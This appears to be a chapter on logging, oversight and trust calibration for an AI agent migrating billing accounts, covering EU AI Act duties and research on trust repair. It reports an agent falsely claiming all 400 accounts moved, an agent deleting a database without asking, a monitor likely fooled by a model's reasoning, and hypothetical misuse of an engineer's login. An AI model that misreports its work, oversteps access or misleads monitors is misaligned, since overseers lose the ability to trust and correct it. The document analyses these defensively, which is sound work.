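The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12* requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to build it so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Providers must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

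None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, postponed them:

| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
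| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review warns against reading the amendment as a general pause, because it postponed only some of the act's obligations.

Whether an agent is classified as high-risk depends on its use, so a team should check again whenever it gives an agent a new kind of work. An agent that copies billing records probably isn't high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems could well apply if the same company used an agent to assess whether customers deserved credit.

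Deployers of high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that evidence of this should go beyond an organisational chart and include the reviewer's name, what they may decide, when they must intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The migration team could keep the same record voluntarily, since it would make any later investigation much easier.

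### How much to record and who will read it

Recording everything gives investigators the best chance of a faithful replay, but the agent's inputs include customers' names, payment histories and disputes, as well as colleagues' conversations if it reads the team channel. People who know the company stores all of this may move sensitive discussions elsewhere, as some of Team Agent's users did, and the agent then misses information it needs.

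The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also limits how long organisations may keep personal data. datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for planning log retention for high-risk systems. But six months can be too short to investigate an incident. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents in August 2026, although it had happened in January, so deleting the transcripts after six months would have removed the evidence.

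The migration team could keep ordinary log entries for 13 months, recording the account number, the version of the record, the action and the result, but no customer names or messages. Full inputs and written reasoning would go into a separate store that only two named people can open, and the software would delete them after three months. By then, most monthly customers will have received two or three invoices and noticed any mistake. An annual customer might not notice for a year, when the team could still see what the agent did but could no longer replay it.

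Engineers also have limited time to read logs. If 400 accounts produce 12 log entries each, an engineer who spends ten seconds on each entry needs more than 13 hours to read them all. In seconds, a script can count the accounts and list every refusal, missing result and change outside the current batch. The engineer can then read those entries closely, along with a random sample of the rest in case the script checks for the wrong things.

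Anthropic did something similar on a much larger scale. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent and missed a set that included the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read them. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

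An agent's reasoning may persuade an AI reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitoring systems would probably not have flagged an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Having the reviewer judge the actions before reading the reasoning may help, though none of these investigations tested that.

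### "All 400 accounts moved"

Suppose the agent finishes the last batch on 4 June. At 16:40 the finance director asks in the team channel whether the migration is complete, and the agent replies, "All 400 accounts moved." The checking script has found no differences, but it compares only accounts that have reached the new system. The day engineer decides to check the claim.

**State of the world.** She counts 393 migrated accounts in the new system, each with a different key. Accounts 131, 308, 344, 359, 371, 388 and 396 are still active in the old one, so the agent's statement is false. Every customer is still active in exactly one system, so the false report has not affected anyone's bill.

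**Action log.** The log shows 393 accounts switched, 352 under the agent's login and 41 under the engineers' logins. Six of the remaining seven were on hold. Accounts 131 and 308 were waiting for the billing specialist, and 344, 359, 371 and 388 were annual accounts waiting for an engineer. For account 396, the log contains a request to switch it at 16:12 but no result. The old system's log shows a timeout at that moment.

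Six accounts stayed behind because the agent followed the team's rules, and one because of a technical failure. Neither reason explains the false report. According to the log, the software compacted the agent's history at 15:55, which is one possible cause.

When the engineer asks the agent why it said 400, it replies that it "lost track of the held accounts during compaction". This self-report sounds plausible, but the agent may have read the log and offered the most likely explanation.

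Just before it messaged the finance director, the agent wrote in its reasoning, "Batches 1 to 20 finished. 20 × 20 = 400." On the team's progress list, "finished" meant someone had dealt with every account in the batch, including by putting it on hold. The agent may have taken it to mean every account had moved.

The engineer now has two explanations. Either compaction removed the held accounts from the agent's context, or the word "finished" misled it. She replays the final question on the copied systems, 20 times under each of three conditions:

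| What she changed | Runs in which the agent claimed 400 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 of 20 |
| Added the seven unmoved accounts to the agent's summary | 15 of 20 |
| Replaced "finished" with "attempted" in the progress list | 2 of 20 |

Restoring the missing information made a difference of only two runs, which could easily be due to chance, while changing one word had a large effect. The agent's own explanation was probably wrong, or at best accounted for a small part of the result, and its written reasoning was closer to the right answer. The engineer could not have known which to believe without the replay.

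She writes this account for the team:

> At 16:40 on 4 June the agent reported that it had moved 400 accounts, but the new system contained 393. Six accounts were on hold under our rules, and the switch of account 396 timed out. The agent probably calculated the total from batches marked "finished". The false total appeared in 17 of 20 replays with that word and in 2 of 20 after we changed it. We don't know why it still appeared twice. We found no evidence that the agent meant to hide the seven accounts.

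The last sentence is a limited claim, because the agent could have had such intentions even if its written reasoning didn't mention them. The engineer corrects the message to the finance director and retries account 396 with the same key. She also changes the progress list to show counts, such as "18 switched, 2 on hold", and has the script supply the total whenever someone asks how many accounts have moved.

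## Raising or cutting trust after experience

The migration agent wrongly told the finance director that all 400 accounts had moved. The director may now stop believing its reports, and its next total may also be wrong. An apology might restore the director's trust without making the next total more accurate. Rewording the progress list makes another false total less likely, whether or not the director trusts the agent again. The team needs to treat these two repairs separately, because people's renewed confidence in an agent is no reason to give it more permissions.

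### What apologies and explanations repair

Most experiments on trust repair use robots. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) distinguishes four strategies. An apology expresses regret, a denial puts the blame elsewhere, an explanation gives the reason for a mistake, and a promise commits to doing better.

In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) compared all four after repeated mistakes. Each participant worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked out boxes, and the participant checked their serial numbers before they went onto a conveyor belt. Each pair handled ten boxes and lost time and points for each wrong one. The experiment had 240 participants, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023).

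After a robot had made three mistakes, no repair strategy had fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored their belief that it meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity. Denials were the least effective. The researchers measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so they couldn't tell whether an earlier repair had worked temporarily. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds that the robot's continued mistakes may have left too little time for trust to recover.

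People may also have been right not to regain full trust. A robot that picks three wrong boxes in such a short task is less able than it first seemed, and a strategy that fully restored people's confidence would have misled them.

Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies, covering 3,763 participants, to compare trust repair strategies with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful", as Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. Results for the other strategies vary between individual experiments. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that even denial worked, while *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found compensation the most effective.

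A robot can raise trust by acknowledging a failure, even when it can't identify what went wrong. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that failed three times. On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 after the first failure and changed much less after that. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one, people trusted it more if it acknowledged a problem. Trust after a vague "Something might have gone wrong with me" did not differ significantly from trust after a correct diagnosis followed by a correction, though a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

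The cause an agent gives for a failure also affects how trust recovers. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), people followed a virtual human or a robot through a simulated military mission. After running into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly chosen a faster, riskier route. Admitting an error restored people's belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while admitting a choice restored only their belief in its ability.

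At work, the stated cause of an error may be wrong. The migration agent blamed compaction for its false total, but replays suggested that the word "finished" was the cause. A colleague who accepted the agent's explanation might have forgiven the agent and then fixed the wrong thing.

People also react differently to the same failure. In *Understanding Human-Agent Teaming*, a mixed-methods study by Robbins-Roth, Carmody and colleagues (2025), participants spent an hour on a simulated search-and-rescue mission with four autonomous agents, one of which failed them twice. The five conditions varied whether nobody, individual agents or the full team tried to repair trust. Participants rated their trust throughout and afterwards wrote about their emotions, changes in performance, blame, loss of trust and whether they had expected the failure. These responses and individual differences explained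 a significant part of the variation in how trust broke down. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to let permissions depend on who was on shift, because one engineer might revoke everything after a wrong balance that another would consider minor.

### Whether an apology predicts what a model will do

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database admitted that it should have asked first, but a language model can write such an admission without acting any differently afterwards. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether apologies predict behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

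The researchers told each model how the previous round had gone and asked whether it wanted to apologise. They then showed the messages to both players, which were copies of the same model, and asked for their next moves. These are the results for free apologies after the model had defected:

| Model | Who had defected | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|---|
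| Claude Opus 4.8 | The model alone | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both players | 79% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Both players | 49% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | The model alone | 96% | Too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The model alone | 99% | Too few cases |

An apology from Claude was a fairly good sign, while an apology from Mistral after mutual defection was a bad one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every defection, so their apologies added almost no information. Anyone who knew which model was playing could have predicted its move without reading the message.

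In a second experiment, the models could also compensate the other player by taking on some of its penalty. When only one player had defected, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini were followed by mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral were not. The models chose when to apologise, so neither experiment shows that apologising changed their behaviour. The game also tests only choices, and an agent's willingness to cooperate won't correct an error such as misreading a discount code.

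An agent may promise to do better but be unable to keep the promise. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise empty when nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out, such as "I'll remember that next time" from an agent with no memory between sessions. They gave models 293 requests that called for something to happen later. Without tools or any description of their limits, four small open models failed in 45.9% of responses, either by making an empty promise or by claiming to have done something they hadn't. For requests to remember something, the rate was 82%. The far more capable GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, though it also judged its own answers.

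Telling the small models what they could and couldn't do lowered the failure rate by 20.9 percentage points. Having them rewrite replies that a checker had flagged lowered it by 42.5 points. Both fixes mostly replace a false promise with an honest refusal, so the user still has to arrange the reminder some other way. Likewise, if the migration agent says it will check discounts from now on, somebody has to make sure that happens. The team did this by adding discounts to the checking script, which works whether or not the agent remembers.

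Models may also break promises they could keep. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that nine models departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6% of scenarios across six games. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the rate may differ for promises that models choose themselves.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose managing trust during the work as well as repairing it after a failure. They aim for "satisficing" trust, meaning enough trust for the task at hand. They have search-and-rescue teams with mobile robots in mind.

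Before a mission, the team surveys people's trust, explains how the robots make decisions, and agrees when a robot must hand control back. During the mission, software estimates trust from people's behaviour and compares it with what the current task requires. If trust is too low, the robot can try to build it, or a person can take more control so that the task requires less trust. If trust is too high, the system can warn people about the robot's limits, which Webb and Hunt call trust dampening. Afterwards, the team reviews the logs and simulates what other actions might have achieved.

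The level of trust an agent needs depends on the consequences of a mistake. An unreliable drone near civilians would get less autonomy, while a trusted rover mapping an empty building might get full autonomy.

One behavioural measure is movement synchrony, the degree to which a person and a robot move in step. Researchers tested it with 22 participants, who each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres. In one condition, the researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. The change in people's trust, measured by surveys before and after the mission, correlated with their synchrony with the robot they used most.

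The researchers checked synchrony against what people said they felt, so at best it tracks how much people trust a robot, not whether the robot is trustworthy. A person may move perfectly in sync with a robot that is about to fail.

The difference matters most when software acts on the measure. Suppose the migration agent bills annual customers twice in batch 9, and reviewers start opening its balance reports again. A system that treated this as damaged trust might have the agent reassure the reviewers, who might then stop checking when checking is most useful. Dampening and the later review could correct excessive trust, but only if the team has separate evidence of how well the agent performs. Webb and Hunt present an outline and acknowledge that their measures need more evidence.

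The billing agent has no body, so the team would have to measure reliance, for instance by counting how often reviewers open its reports. It could then compare that count with the agent's failure rate for each kind of account. Reviewers need a warning if they open few reports on accounts where the agent often fails, and they could spend their time elsewhere if they open every report on accounts where it almost never does. The team should base the agent's permissions only on its performance.

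### How far one failure should change the estimate

To update an estimate of the failure rate, a team needs a prior, which is how likely each possible rate seemed before testing. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the expected failure rate after n runs with f failures is (f + 1)/(n + 2).

After 60 clean practice batches, the migration agent's expected failure rate is 1/62, or 1.6%. If the next batch fails, the estimate rises to 2/63, or 3.2%. Bringing it back to 1.6% would take 61 more clean batches, about three times as many as the whole migration contains.

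Both figures are averages over a range of possible rates. There is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 4.8% before the failure and below 7.4% after it. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, the averages would be 0.8% and 2.4%. Like the rule of three, the formula assumes independent runs, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) points out that nobody can be certain of this in practice.

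Even a perfect estimate of the average would be a poor guide to permissions, because it treats all failures alike. Each of these failures in the 61st batch would raise it to 3.2%:

| What went wrong | What it could affect | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A balance is 1p out because of rounding, and the script catches it | No customers | Correct the rounding and keep the permission |
| The agent misreads an old discount code | Every customer with that code | Put those accounts on hold |
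| The agent reports a check it didn't run | Every earlier report | Compare the reports with the log, and stop relying on new ones |
| The agent uses an engineer's login to change an annual account | Everything that login can reach | Block all changes and remove the login |

The cause of a failure can also show that one average combines two very different failure rates. Suppose the failed batch was the first to contain the discount code. Batches without the code still have a record of 60 clean runs, so their estimated failure rate stays at 1.6%. Batches with the code have had only one run, which failed, so their estimate is 2/3, or 67%. That estimate is very uncertain, but it is a good reason to hold accounts with the code and carry on with the rest.

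A team can excuse any failure by splitting the record like this, because every failed batch has something unusual about it. It should therefore test the suspected cause, for example by running ten practice batches with the code and ten without. If both groups fail about equally often, the code probably isn't the cause, and the restriction has to cover all monthly accounts.

A run with no reported failures is a reason to trust an agent more only if somebody would have noticed a failure. The batches with the missing discounts, for example, had passed the script. Once the team discovers such a gap in its checks, it has to recheck the earlier batches before it can use them as evidence about how the agent handles discounts.

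### When the model changes

An agent's past record counts for less after a move to a new model version, because the results came from the old one. Upgrades can also make an agent worse at some things, as happened with Google's voice models and their handling of interruptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes statistical methods for using an old system's record to support claims about its replacement, given evidence that the replacement is "no worse".

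A simple way to give partial credit is to count each old run as a fraction of a new one. If the team counts it as a quarter, the 60 clean batches become 15, and the new version starts with an expected failure rate of 1/17, or 5.9%. After 20 clean batches of its own, the expected rate falls to 1/37, or 2.7%. Without credit for the old record, it would be 1/22, or 4.5%.

The choice of a quarter is a judgement, and the team can inform it by running both versions on the same practice batches, including every case that has ever gone wrong. If the new version fails on a kind of account that the old one handled, the old record should not count towards trust in the new version for that kind. The team can reuse the access limits, the checking script and the practice batches because they don't depend on the model.

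### Widening, narrowing and restoring permissions

The team can agree on criteria before the first live batch, when nobody is annoyed with the agent or in a hurry:

| Task | Widen | Narrow | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch monthly accounts | From five at a time to 20, after ten clean live batches | After a wrong balance or billing period that the script missed, back to five, with similar accounts on hold | After the team has fixed the cause and the agent has passed 20 practice batches that contain it |
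| Switch annual accounts | From read-only to five at a time, after 60 clean practice batches of annual accounts | After any double charge, back to read-only | After the same steps, with the billing specialist's agreement |
| Email customers about disputes | From drafts to routine confirmations, after the specialist has approved 50 drafts unchanged | After any false statement to a customer, back to drafts | After the team has fixed the cause and the specialist has approved 50 more drafts unchanged |

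The number of approved drafts an agent needs before it is trusted with more is a judgment call, and it should be higher where a failure could do more harm. Even 50 approvals are weak evidence that the agent is reliable if the specialist reviewing the drafts has stopped reading closely, so a colleague should plant a few errors among the drafts to see whether the specialist catches them.

Anyone on the team should be able to narrow an agent's permissions quickly and with little proof, even before the cause of a problem is clear, just as anyone should be able to pause it. A named person should decide whether to widen or restore a permission, based on evidence from the same kind of task. The agent can then gain more freedom, as some of Team Agent's users wanted, but only for one kind of task at a time.

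Dishonest reports and the use of someone else's login are exceptions to this task-by-task approach. Either one casts doubt on the records and limits that every other permission relies on, so the team should review all the agent's permissions. If the team can't find the cause of a failure, it can keep the narrower permission or add a check that would catch the same failure if it happened again.

The false total of 400 warrants a smaller change, because the account switches themselves had passed the script's checks. The agent can keep switching accounts, but the script should still supply the totals. Even with the reworded progress list, the agent got the total wrong in 2 of 20 replays, so its expected failure rate on that question is 3/22, or about 14%.
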